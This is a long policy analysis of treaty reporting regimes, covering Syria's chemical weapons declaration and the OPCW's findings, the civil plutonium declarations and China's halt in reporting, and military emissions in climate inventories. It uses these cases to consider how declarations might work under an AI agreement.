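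One difficulty is that governments choose how seriously to report. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that whether states reported to the same committee depended heavily on their neighbours' practice, their own commitment to human rights and their administrative capacity. A reforming justice minister might both send a better report and stop the police from beating prisoners, in which case the report would not have caused the improvement. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but seldom remove it. Reporting may also bring more abuse to light, making a country appear to get worse while it is improving, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting.

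A later article, *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020), sets out the likely mechanisms. Officials may absorb the standards they are asked about. Ministries may learn where their practice falls short and acquire the staff to correct it. Campaigners can use the report and the committee's response to demand change, and lawmakers and judges can build the recommendations into domestic law. Repetition matters because each new report reopens the subject. For example, a government that promised in one round to record police interviews but has not done so has to explain why in the next.

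The biological reports have no expert committee, no public questioning and no recommendations to answer. Compiling them does make ministries talk to each other, and can show a government which laboratories it is responsible for. But 42 per cent of the responsible officials polled in 2024 had been doing the work for only one or two years, and many countries give these officials no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Those conditions make it difficult to form a habit of reporting, and the disappointing results may be due as much to the design of the reports as to military secrecy.

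### Domestic pressure and a classified programme

Better design would still leave the problem of secrecy. Each of the domestic mechanisms depends on somebody who knows enough to object.

A prisoner who has been tortured knows what happened and may be able to tell a lawyer. The families in Sverdlovsk knew that their relatives had died of anthrax, but the authorities blamed bad meat, so the families had no reason to campaign against a weapons laboratory and nothing to put in a shadow report. Courts face the same obstacle because they need a complainant and evidence, and a government can often withhold evidence on national security grounds.

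Ministries are not much better placed, because the official who compiles the report has to ask the defence ministry what it does and usually has to accept the answer. In a secret programme, the people who know the facts have the most to lose by disclosing them. Repeating the exercise each year, as Soviet officials did for five years, may teach them how to word a safe reply.

The press can get further, but only with a leak, which is how the American projects of 2001 became public. Critics could then use the annual reports in a way their designers had not intended, by pointing to the missing projects and asking why the government had left them out. This is a weaker form of the argument from documented violations. It depended on a free press and sources willing to talk, and the Soviet Union of the 1980s had little of either.

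Staff are the most plausible source of information about a classified programme. The convention requires each party to prohibit biological weapons at home, so a scientist who is told to make one may have the law on their side. Pasechnik had no independent court, inspector or parliamentary committee he could safely approach, and he took his evidence to Britain. Where such bodies exist and their members have security clearance, they could ask the people running a secret programme some of the questions that the torture committee asks in public. The public would have to trust these bodies' conclusions, which a foreign rival would have little reason to do.

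## Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes declarations legally binding and has inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check them. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW has never accepted its declaration as complete. The OPCW recorded the gaps for more than a decade, and since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, it has been able to search for what Syria left out. The OPCW's record is therefore a good test of the claim that a declaration turns concealment into a documented violation.

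### What Syria had to declare

Within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has, where they are, and any plant it has used to make them since 1946. It must then destroy them under inspection. The armed forces are not exempt. Even an empty bomb counts as a chemical weapon if it is designed to release poison. States may keep toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, which makes chlorine somewhat ambiguous, since it purifies water but can also serve as a crude weapon. The nerve agent sarin has no comparable civilian use.

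On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, reports that more than 1,400 civilians were killed, though estimates vary. Assad's government denied responsibility but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September to avert airstrikes (AP, 2026). On 27 September, the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council set the terms for destroying Syria's weapons.

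Syria declared 26 locations, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). It also declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors have verified that all 27 were destroyed. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* puts the declared chemical agents at about 1,300 tonnes. Other countries destroyed the chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it did some good because nobody could use the declared chemicals again. A declaration of AI computing capacity would not have this effect unless the agreement also required states to give up some of that capacity.

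### How the gaps became a violation

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to work with Syrian officials on the gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. The OPCW has reported 26 outstanding issues since then and resolved seven. It says the other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not verify. The public reports do not describe each issue, and the number of issues is a poor guide to the size of the hidden programme, since one might concern a missing document and another a missing stockpile.

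The Assad government amended its declaration repeatedly. Amending a declaration can be a sign of cooperation, but each time the government was also admitting that the previous version was wrong.

Syria kept all its rights in the OPCW for six years despite the unresolved issues. This changed after an investigation into attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in western Syria. The OPCW's members had created a team in 2018 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town twice and chlorine on its hospital once.

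In July 2020 the Executive Council used that finding against the declaration. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, explains its reasoning, which has three steps:

1. Syria had declared what it said were all its chemical weapons, and inspectors had overseen their destruction.
2. The Syrian air force had since used sarin.
3. Syria therefore had chemical weapons that it had not declared.

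The Council could conclude from the sarin attacks that Syria's declaration was false or incomplete, without finding a hidden store. Syria could not claim that the sarin came from a lawful military reserve, because the convention allows no such reserve. If the convention had exempted military stocks, the attacks would still have been illegal, but they would not have shown that the declaration was false or incomplete.

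The reasoning has a limit. According to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs, it was clear by 2020 that Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. Both would breach the convention, but only keeping sarin would mean that the original declaration was incomplete in 2013.

The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the convention's parties voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Syria lost its votes in the OPCW and its rights to stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. It remained a party to the convention, with all its obligations. According to AP, no member had received such a penalty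 before.

The declaration made it easier to justify suspending Syria's rights, because the Council could cite a specific duty and list what Syria had to do to meet it. But Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, stresses that the suspension arose from the use of chemical weapons, not a technical dispute over paperwork. The timing supports him, because gaps in the declaration had been on record since 2014 but the parties suspended Syria's rights only after investigators had linked its air force to particular attacks.

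### Why the penalty did not stop the attacks

Losing its voting rights at the OPCW was a small penalty for a government fighting for survival. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, although it signalled that the parties would not accept violations.

The attacks apparently continued. In November 2025 Mohamad Katoub, the new government's envoy to the OPCW, said there had been more than 200 chemical attacks since late 2012, the last on 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell, according to Syria's state news agency, SANA. Katoub represents a government that fought Assad, and OPCW investigators have confirmed far fewer cases. By January 2026 they had identified the perpetrators in seven, according to Defence24, which also reports that the Islamic State group had used chemical weapons. Even so, there is no sign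 the suspension changed Assad's behaviour.

Stronger measures depended on governments that disagreed about Syria. The Security Council had threatened in 2013 to act if Syria failed to comply, but Russia and China vetoed a sanctions resolution in February 2017. The United States bombed a Syrian air base that April, and joined Britain and France in striking suspected chemical weapons sites a year later. Both strikes responded to reported attacks on civilians, not to gaps in the declaration. As with North Korea's referral to the Security Council, other governments had grounds to act on a well-documented violation but did not agree on what to do.

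Assad might have used more sarin without inspections and publicity, particularly if he had kept the declared chemicals. Any reduction in attacks is difficult to measure because nobody can know how many would otherwise have happened.

The investigators' findings have outlasted the penalty. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares war-crimes cases. In September 2026, Syria's representative told the Security Council that his country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons. The new authorities have also arrested 18 people linked to the programme, including senior officers and scientists.

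### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The OPCW's then director-general, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspection teams followed in March. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025), he described the previous period as "11 years of obstruction" and said his staff would probably have to visit more than a hundred sites in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 sites and judged that at least four could contain things Syria should have declared.

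Samples that inspectors took from decaying, buried barrels in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January 2026 revealed a second agent. In a speech that SANA published in November 2026, the emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, said the new government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

The most important discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors went to several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the coast. The OPCW reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. In a statement carried by SANA, the Syrian mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 ground-launched munitions like those used at Ghouta, and reported ingredients for sarin.

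Syria amended its declaration in June. In the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu says Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the empty bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014.

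The work was still under way in late November 2026. SANA reported that Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the convention's parties that inspectors had found more equipment at the start of the month, probably for making or using chemical weapons. According to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*, Syria asked for a timetable to finish the inspections and destruction.

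### What the old list of issues got right

The table compares the OPCW's earlier concerns with what has come to light.

| Earlier concern | Found or declared by November 2026 | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared munitions | 79 bombs and ground-launched munitions, by Syria's count | How many more exist, and when Syria made them |
| Undeclared or unverified agents | Two agents in buried barrels, and ingredients for sarin | The total quantity, and what happened to the rest |
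| Undeclared production facilities | One more facility, and equipment that may have served for production | The full extent of the production network |

The inspectors were right on the main point, that Syria had not declared everything. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes Arias as saying the May discovery confirmed what his staff had repeatedly concluded since 2014. Critics had blamed the inspectors for the dispute, and in September 2026 Russia's representative still accused the OPCW of dragging out the process for political reasons for more than ten years. That accusation is hard to reconcile with a store of undeclared bombs. The new government has reasons to expose its predecessor, but OPCW inspectors saw the munitions themselves.

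The old record was much less informative about quantities and locations. As late as November 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* described the status, amounts and locations of the remaining agents as unknown. The OPCW had warned of large quantities, but the finds announced so far do not include a large stock of finished nerve agent. Assad's forces may have used or destroyed it, it may have leaked or decayed, or inspectors may not have reached it yet. Some evidence has already disappeared. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

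The record did help the new authorities decide where to search. In January 2026, four months before the May discovery, the OPCW and Syria were already discussing visits to high-priority sites near the coast, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. But it is unclear how many of the hundred suspected sites the OPCW knew about before Assad fell and how many were added later from witnesses and captured documents. The Syrian mission credits the discovery to its own intelligence work, with advice from other governments. It also says its teams' reports have made the list much shorter.

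Some of the suspected sites will therefore turn out to have no connection to the missing items. An inspectorate can be right that a declaration is incomplete and still be wrong about many of the places where it suspects those items are. The open issues in Syria's declaration could show that something was missing, but finding it took a new government willing to open military bases and question the people who had worked there.

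### Restoring Syria's rights before the file was complete

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although 19 of the 26 issues remained open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to first complete all the measures demanded in 2020, and the OPCW reported in May 2026 that Syria had completed none of them. The Council could still restore the rights because the convention's parties had agreed in November 2025 to let it take progress into account. They added that their decision set no precedent.

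The Council had good reasons to be flexible. A government that opens its sites usually has to report more violations than one that keeps them closed. If every new discovery had prolonged the penalty, Syria would have had a reason to stop looking. The new leaders had also inherited the programme rather than run it, so continuing to punish them would have done little to deter the people responsible.

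The decision nevertheless weakened the link between making a complete declaration and regaining rights. Another government might expect similar leniency despite the parties' statement about precedent. This risk is limited because Syria's case followed a revolution and visible cooperation, which a government still hiding weapons could not easily imitate. Syria is also still obliged to resolve the open issues.

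### Whether publicity can spread violations

The argument from documented violations depends on the premise that exposing a cheat strengthens the rule. If Carnegie and Carson are right that publicity can also weaken a rule, keeping quiet about violations may sometimes protect it better. States that comply only because they believe most others comply may start cheating once they learn how common cheating is.

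An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one of ten states is secretly cheating. The second state would cheat if it knew of one other cheat, the third if it knew of two, and so on. If someone exposes the first state, the second starts cheating too, and the rule collapses as each new violation becomes public and prompts the next. But if the second state would cheat only after learning of two others, exposing the first has no effect on anyone else. The outcome depends on how tempted the other states already are, which outsiders can rarely observe.

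Recent events could be read as support for the argument. In November 2026 the United Kingdom said that the rule against chemical weapons was under greater pressure than at any time since states signed the convention. *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the British energy department (DESNZ), accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and refers to allegations about Sudan. These accusations came after years of publicity about Syria.

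Britain draws a different conclusion. In October it told the Executive Council that leaving repeated violations unchallenged would erode the rule and embolden others, according to the Foreign Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. On this view, governments learn to cheat by watching others escape punishment. Britain is a party to the dispute with Russia, but its explanation fits the sequence of events at least as well as Carnegie and Carson's. The timing alone cannot establish either explanation, and there is no evidence that anyone in Russia or Sudan was copying Syria.

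The OPCW would also have hidden little by staying silent about the gaps in Syria's declaration. Thousands of people saw the attacks or treated the victims, so other governments would still have known that Syria was using chemical weapons. Silence would have left Syria's denials unanswered. The publicity about Syria did not lead other countries that had declared chemical weapons to stop destroying them. They finished destroying their declared stocks, though most had committed to this long before.

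Carnegie and Carson's argument is more persuasive when a violation is hidden and rivals badly want the weapon. A secret AI project could meet both conditions. If a government announced that a rival had an undeclared data centre, other states might decide that the agreement was failing and speed up their own projects. They would have less reason to do so if the announcement came with a credible plan to inspect the site or penalise its owner. In Syria's case, the OPCW's members agreed on publicity long before they agreed on a penalty, and the penalty was weak.

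## Civil plutonium reports that leave out military stocks

The governments of Iraq, North Korea, the Soviet Union and Syria hid weapons work that a treaty forbade. Under a civilian-only AI agreement, undeclared military work would be lawful. The nearest nuclear counterpart is a set of guidelines under which nine governments agreed to publish annual figures for their civil plutonium. Five of them have nuclear weapons and are allowed to leave out the plutonium for those weapons.

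### What the nine governments report

In December 1992 the IAEA began a series of meetings among the countries with the largest civil plutonium holdings, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004). Five years later the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland adopted common guidelines. The agency circulated them in March 1998 as INFCIRC/549.

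The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) covers plutonium in peaceful use that has been separated from spent fuel, including any in fresh reactor fuel. It also covers military plutonium once a government has designated it as no longer required for defence. Each government decides what to designate. China and Russia said they would report such plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful uses.

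On the annual form, governments report four national totals: plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, in manufacture, in finished fuel, and elsewhere. They round each figure to the nearest 100 kg and may report anything under 50 kg as "less than 50 kg". At the IAEA's figure of about 8 kg per weapon, rounding can hide roughly six weapons' worth in each total. The form also does not record isotopic composition, so it does not distinguish weapon-grade plutonium from the kind that power reactors normally produce, which is less suitable for weapons.

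A second form estimates how much plutonium remains inside spent fuel. China's 1997 note committed it to the first form but not the second.

Nobody audits the figures. The nine governments asked the IAEA only to pass their statements on to its members. Inspectors check some of the plutonium under separate safeguards agreements, and readers can compare a few entries across countries. Japan, for example, keeps 35.8 tonnes of its plutonium in Britain and France, which report foreign-owned stocks of 24.1 and 14.45 tonnes. Readers can't make such a comparison for plutonium that a country makes and keeps at home.

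The table gives the latest totals, for the end of 2024. They come from *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

| State | Declared civil plutonium in the country | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 tonnes | Owns 116.8 tonnes of it |
| France | 113.7 tonnes | Owns 99.25 tonnes of it |
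| Russia | 66.1 tonnes | Up from 64.9 tonnes a year earlier |
| United States | 49.4 tonnes | Mostly former military plutonium |
| Japan | 8.6 tonnes | Owns 44.4 tonnes in all |
| Belgium | Under 50 kg | |
| Switzerland | Under 2 kg | |
| Germany | None | |
| China | No report | 40.9 kg at the end of 2016 |

The total was about 379 tonnes. Inspectors from the IAEA or Euratom, its European counterpart, safeguard about 146 tonnes of it. For the rest, outsiders have only the owners' various commitments not to use it for military purposes.

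### What China's reports revealed before they stopped

China first reported separated civil plutonium for the end of 2010, when it had 13.8 kg, according to IPFM's *Countries*. By the end of 2016 it had 40.9 kg. It could have written "less than 50 kg" both times, so it disclosed more than the form required.

China's declarations of civil plutonium were informative even though the amounts were small. Its pilot reprocessing plant, at the Jiuquan nuclear complex in Gansu province, can handle 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 500 kg of plutonium. At full capacity, the plant would have produced about 3,000 kg between the end of 2010 and the end of 2016, but the declared stock grew by only 27 kg. If the declarations were honest, an analyst who knew only the plant's capacity would have overestimated its output about a hundredfold.

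China sent its last report on 18 September 2017. The covering note, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), described the figures as part of China's "commitment under the Guidelines". More than two years later, IPFM's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018) still listed the next report as "not yet submitted". By March 2026 eight reports were missing, but China was never officially late because the guidelines set no deadline.

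Meanwhile, China was building plants that could separate far more plutonium. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, describes three at Jinta, also in Gansu, each of which can probably process 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The first seems to have started by mid-2025 and could separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year. The second is complete and the third is under construction.

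Zhang had no official announcement, so he inferred partly from satellite images that the first plant was running. The images showed plumes above the chimneys of a steam plant, and reprocessing needs steam. Such images can show that a plant is operating but not how much plutonium it produces. For the older pilot plant, he used a conference report that it had reached its normal capacity in 2017. He estimated that China might have accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes of civil plutonium by 2026, about a hundred times the last declared figure. This kind of estimate, based on capacity, would have been badly wrong for the years before 2017.

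China has also built two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu, on its south-east coast. Fast reactors can breed plutonium in a blanket of uranium around the core. The first began trial operation in 2023, and the second probably followed in autumn 2026, according to Zhang (2026). Thermal images from October were consistent with the second reactor running, but the two share a cooling-water outlet, so its temperature does not indicate which one was running.

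### How others used the figures and the silence

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2022) told Congress that China had become less transparent as its nuclear capabilities grew, and cited China's halt in civil plutonium reporting as an example. It judged that China intended to use its new civil plants to make warhead material in the near term. The 2023 edition called this likely. It added that China had described the fast reactors as a "national defense investment project" and had refused calls to put its civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards.

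The missing reports probably contributed little to that judgement. The Pentagon could cite the reactors, the reprocessing plants and a growing arsenal, and its source for the halt was a Western think tank. The Department of Defense's 2025 edition says the fast reactors will "reestablish" China's ability to make weapon-grade plutonium, without mentioning the reports in that passage. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, warns against reading much into such omissions, because the new format focuses on recent information.

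Others doubted the Pentagon's conclusion from the start. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Sees Faster Chinese Nuclear Expansion* reports that James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, thought China was quite likely to resume military production but was not convinced that it had already decided to. He cited the technical risks and saw little military appeal in the plan. Russia's involvement is another obstacle. The IPFM has noted that China is not allowed to use material from reactors with Russian fuel and technology for military purposes, although outsiders have no obvious way to check.

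The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, reasoned that China's known plutonium would eventually limit its arsenal, but also considered the missing civil plutonium reports and the new plants. It calculated that if China disregarded the political risks, plutonium from civil facilities could supply about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s. This is an estimate of what the plants could support, not of what China has decided to do. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* similarly calculates that one CFR-600 could make 130 to 165 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

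### What a halt in voluntary reports can reveal

A government that stops reporting reveals more than one that leaves an exempt line blank, because it has changed its behaviour. China once thought its figures harmless enough to publish, but evidently later decided they were not worth publishing. The halt broke no treaty, and neither the IAEA nor the other eight governments could demand an explanation under the guidelines.

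A single missing report means little. The United States filed no report for 2023, but it resumed the following year and included some of the missing data. Eight missing reports in a row are hard to explain as an oversight, especially when the government had filed the earlier ones.

The timing suggests a possible reason. If the pilot plant did reach normal capacity in 2017, the first missing report would have shown the stock rising from 41 kg to perhaps 500 kg in one year. A government that planned to use the plutonium in weapons would have wanted to withhold that figure. A government with a purely civil programme might have wanted to withhold it too, if it expected neighbours to be alarmed or did not want to explain why it was separating plutonium before it had reactors to burn it.

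China's halt in reporting is evidence of a military plan only if such a plan makes a halt more likely. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a plan at 30 per cent, and thinks China would stop reporting in 60 per cent of cases with a plan and 40 per cent of cases without one. The halt then raises the estimate to 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the two rates would have to differ much more to justify treating the halt as an admission of a plan.

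Zhang argues that China would benefit from reporting again. If China declared 3 tonnes when analysts expected 4.5, outsiders would learn of a specific gap to ask about. The plant might have run below capacity, a reactor might have used some of the plutonium as fuel, or China might have moved some to its weapons programme, and the form would not show which. It also would not show plutonium bred in the fast reactors' blankets until a plant had separated it, because China never committed to reporting on spent fuel.

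A new report would therefore be most useful for correcting estimates of the civil stock, as the old reports were. Companies' AI reports could similarly help outsiders, who can only estimate how many chips a data centre has, by showing how intensively it uses them.

### Whether reporting spread to military stocks

The United States and Britain have both published histories of their military plutonium. The American history, *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), reported that the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes since 1944 and still had 99.5 tonnes. Britain disclosed a military stock of 7.6 tonnes in its 1998 defence review and published its history in 2000.

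The order of events does not support the argument that modest reporting becomes a habit, although the American and British disclosures seem to at first. The American history appeared almost two years before the nine governments adopted the guidelines, as part of a wider release of nuclear secrets after the Cold War. The British disclosures came later, and the guidelines may have encouraged them, but a new government was also reviewing all of its defence policy at the time. Russia, China and France have published nothing comparable in almost thirty years of civil reporting.

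The histories also show how difficult a complete military declaration would be even for a willing government. The American plutonium stock was 2.8 tonnes smaller than it should have been according to the records, a shortfall large enough for about 350 weapons by the IAEA's measure. Britain had about 0.3 tonnes more than its records could explain. Decades of poor measurement and record-keeping can produce such gaps, so a rival could not have treated either as proof of deceit.

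The civil reports include some military plutonium. The United States declares 49.4 tonnes, of which 44.8 tonnes are "held elsewhere", and the IPFM believes that most of this is still in weapon components. Russia pledged 25 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme to non-military use under a 2010 agreement with the United States, but the IPFM counts this separately from Russia's declared civil stock. This is consistent with Russia's condition that it would report such material only after transferring it to peaceful uses. Neither country reports the plutonium that remains available for weapons.

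Seven of the nine governments said in 1997 that similar guidelines should apply to highly enriched uranium, but only Germany, France and Britain added figures for civil uranium for the end of 2024. Reports on plutonium can also become less detailed. Japan used to break its stock down by facility and process, but in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)*, Matsukubo criticises it for publishing combined figures since 2022.

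Military disclosures can also be intermittent. The United States announced the size of its warhead stockpile in July 2024, three years after the previous release, according to the United Nations (2025), which calls such announcements irregular.

Most estimates of China's military stocks have had to come from outsiders. IPFM's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2018) introduced a reconstruction by Zhang that drew on newly available Chinese publications. The panel estimates China's weapon-grade stock at 2.9 tonnes, plus or minus 0.6 tonnes. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 34*, Acton estimated in July 2020 that China had enough fissile material for about 450 warheads. The Pentagon now believes that China has more than 600 warheads. One of the estimates may be wrong, or China may use less material in each warhead than Acton assumed,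 and a civil report cannot settle which explanation is right.

### The criticism that civil measures miss most of the material

Critics of nuclear security policy argue that governments have concentrated on protecting civil material while military stocks pose most of the danger. The US organisation NTI argued this in 2015 in *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, which estimated that 83 per cent of the world's weapon-usable material was outside civil programmes.

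IPFM estimates for the beginning of 2025 show that the criticism applies much better to uranium than to plutonium.

| Material | World stock | In weapons or available for them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium (unirradiated) | 1,240 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes | 89% |
| Separated plutonium | 570 tonnes | 140 tonnes | 25% |
| Both | 1,810 tonnes | 1,240 tonnes | 69% |

The reports under INFCIRC/549 therefore cover about two-thirds of the world's separated plutonium, but only about a fifth of all the material in the table. The guidelines also require governments to keep 2 kg or more of civil plutonium in a highly protected area, under surveillance and with vetted staff, but they do not apply to bomb factories.

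Defenders of civil measures can reply that 430 tonnes of plutonium outside weapons programmes is an enormous quantity, and that thieves may find a commercial plant or a fuel shipment easier to reach than a guarded military base. Governments were also willing to agree on rules for civil material, and waiting for them to open their arsenals might have produced no rules. These are convincing reasons to have the guidelines. The claim that military stores are safer is harder to assess, because the armed forces that make it publish little evidence for it.

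The boundary between civil and military material also moves. France has said it will, if necessary, make new weapons from plutonium and uranium it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco, a commercial uranium-enrichment company, to help it make reactor fuel for defence. If more companies take on such work, a report limited to civil activity could remain accurate while covering less of what they do.

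## Military emissions in climate reporting

Climate reporting is a better test than plutonium of the objection that a partial agreement legitimises what it leaves out. Plutonium is a poor test because few people expected the nuclear powers to declare their warheads. Governments wrote a military exemption into the climate reporting rules in 1997, internal American documents record why, and almost three decades of reporting have followed.

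### How states report and who reviews them

Parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) compile inventories of the greenhouse gases released on their territory. They calculate most of the figures by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as litres of fuel burned, by a standard emission factor. They then sort the results into numbered categories set out in guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Industrialised countries report every year. Developing countries, which for this purpose still include China, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Israel, report less often.

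The 2015 Paris Agreement is moving both groups to a common system, under rules set out in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). Under this system, states report, technical experts review the reports, and governments then discuss each other's progress, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026). The UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) found that more than 100 parties, with about three-quarters of world emissions, had filed their first reports by April 2025. By September, reviews had begun or finished for more than 40 parties, including China, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025).

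The experts check reports against the guidelines and recommend improvements. They cannot punish a state or demand to see a military base.

### What the Pentagon wanted at Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to set national limits on emissions. The US Defense Department wanted a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, according to *Climate Treaty* (1997), an internal memo from the month before the protocol was adopted. No other agency or White House office supported it. The State Department resisted raising any national security exemption, and its senior negotiator apparently thought that trying and failing to get one would do more harm at home than not trying.

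The Pentagon then sought a narrower set of exemptions, for military fuel used in international transport and for multilateral operations, which it took to include all overseas training. *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), another internal paper, gives the administration's reasons, which do not include secrecy. The administration did not want countries to avoid peacekeeping missions for fear of exceeding their emissions limits, or allies to have a reason to withhold fuel, and it needed American forces to stay ready to fight.

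The parties' decision, reproduced by the UNFCCC (1997), required states to report emissions from two sources separately, outside their national totals: fuel sold for international transport, civilian or military, and multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Emissions from other operations had to count towards the total of at least one country involved.

Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, concludes that the exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the treaty's critics wanted. *National security and climate change* (2022) quotes his account. The wording of the decision supports his conclusion, since it exempted some military emissions from national limits but none from reporting. Parkinson (2025), in *Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting*, calls the result an opt-out from both reporting and cuts, which is a more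 accurate description of later practice than of the decision.

The exemption soon helped to justify a domestic one. In March 1998 Steinberg, Stern and colleagues (1998), in *Climate Change/Military*, advised President Clinton to oppose emissions limits on military operations and training in any future domestic programme. They argued that this would "carry forward the spirit of the Kyoto agreement" and have little effect on total emissions, because operations and training produced only 0.8 per cent of US carbon emissions. By November the administration had decided that domestic climate measures must not impair military operations or training.

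Within three months of Kyoto, officials were citing a limited international exemption in support of a broader domestic one, which is the clearest evidence that an exemption can legitimise what it covers. But the Kyoto decision strengthened a case that already had powerful backers. The Pentagon had asked for the domestic exemption before Kyoto, and the advisers mainly wanted to answer Republican senators who said the treaty would weaken the armed forces.

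The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015) reported that the Paris Agreement does not automatically exempt armed forces, but does not specifically require states to cut military emissions either. The Paris rules also do not explicitly require states to identify military emissions in their reports.

### Where the forms hold or hide military fuel

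The IPCC guidelines ask states to put military fuel use in category 1.A.5, which is for fuel that does not belong elsewhere. They also let states combine figures to protect military information, according to *View your government's military emissions data* on the Military Emissions Gap, a website run by researchers and campaigners. Parkinson describes several other places where military emissions can end up.

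| Place in the reports | Military emissions it may contain | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A.5, other fuel use | Bases (1.A.5a); aircraft, ships and vehicles (1.A.5b) | A military figure, unless the state has mixed in civilian sources |
| 1.A.3, transport | Military flights and voyages | Nothing that identifies them as military |
| 1.A.4, other sectors | Fuel burned at domestic bases | Nothing that identifies it as military |
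| 2.G.2a, military applications | Certain industrial gases, used for example in radar | Usually nothing; only Japan gave a figure for 2023 |
| Memo items | International transport and multilateral operations | A figure outside the national total, if the state gives one |
| Another country's inventory | Bases abroad | Part of the host country's total |

Some military emissions are included in national totals without being labelled as military. If a government reports emissions from heating a barracks under 1.A.4, readers cannot tell that they are military, but they still count towards the national total and any target based on it. Emissions reported as memo items are excluded from both. Campaigners who say that military emissions are exempt often confuse unlabelled emissions with excluded ones, and so overstate how much is missing from national totals.

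### Who reports now

Thirty-seven of 70 countries that the Military Emissions Gap tracks reported some military emissions for 2023, one fewer than for 2022. The Conflict and Environment Observatory's *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025) says only six countries' data earned a "fair" rating for accessibility.

The three largest military spenders are among the worst reporters. In *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*, Alexander (2025) found that the United States had submitted no inventory in 2025. China's latest data, for 2021, mark category 1.A.5, which includes military fuel use, as "not occurring". An army of about two million people uses fuel, so China must either count it elsewhere or leave it out.

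Russia reports a figure for military emissions, but it includes civilian sources. The figure fell from 40 million tonnes in 2020 to 15 million in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then rose to 42 million in 2023. Military fuel use is unlikely to have fallen in 2022, so the figure is useless as a baseline for Russian military activity.

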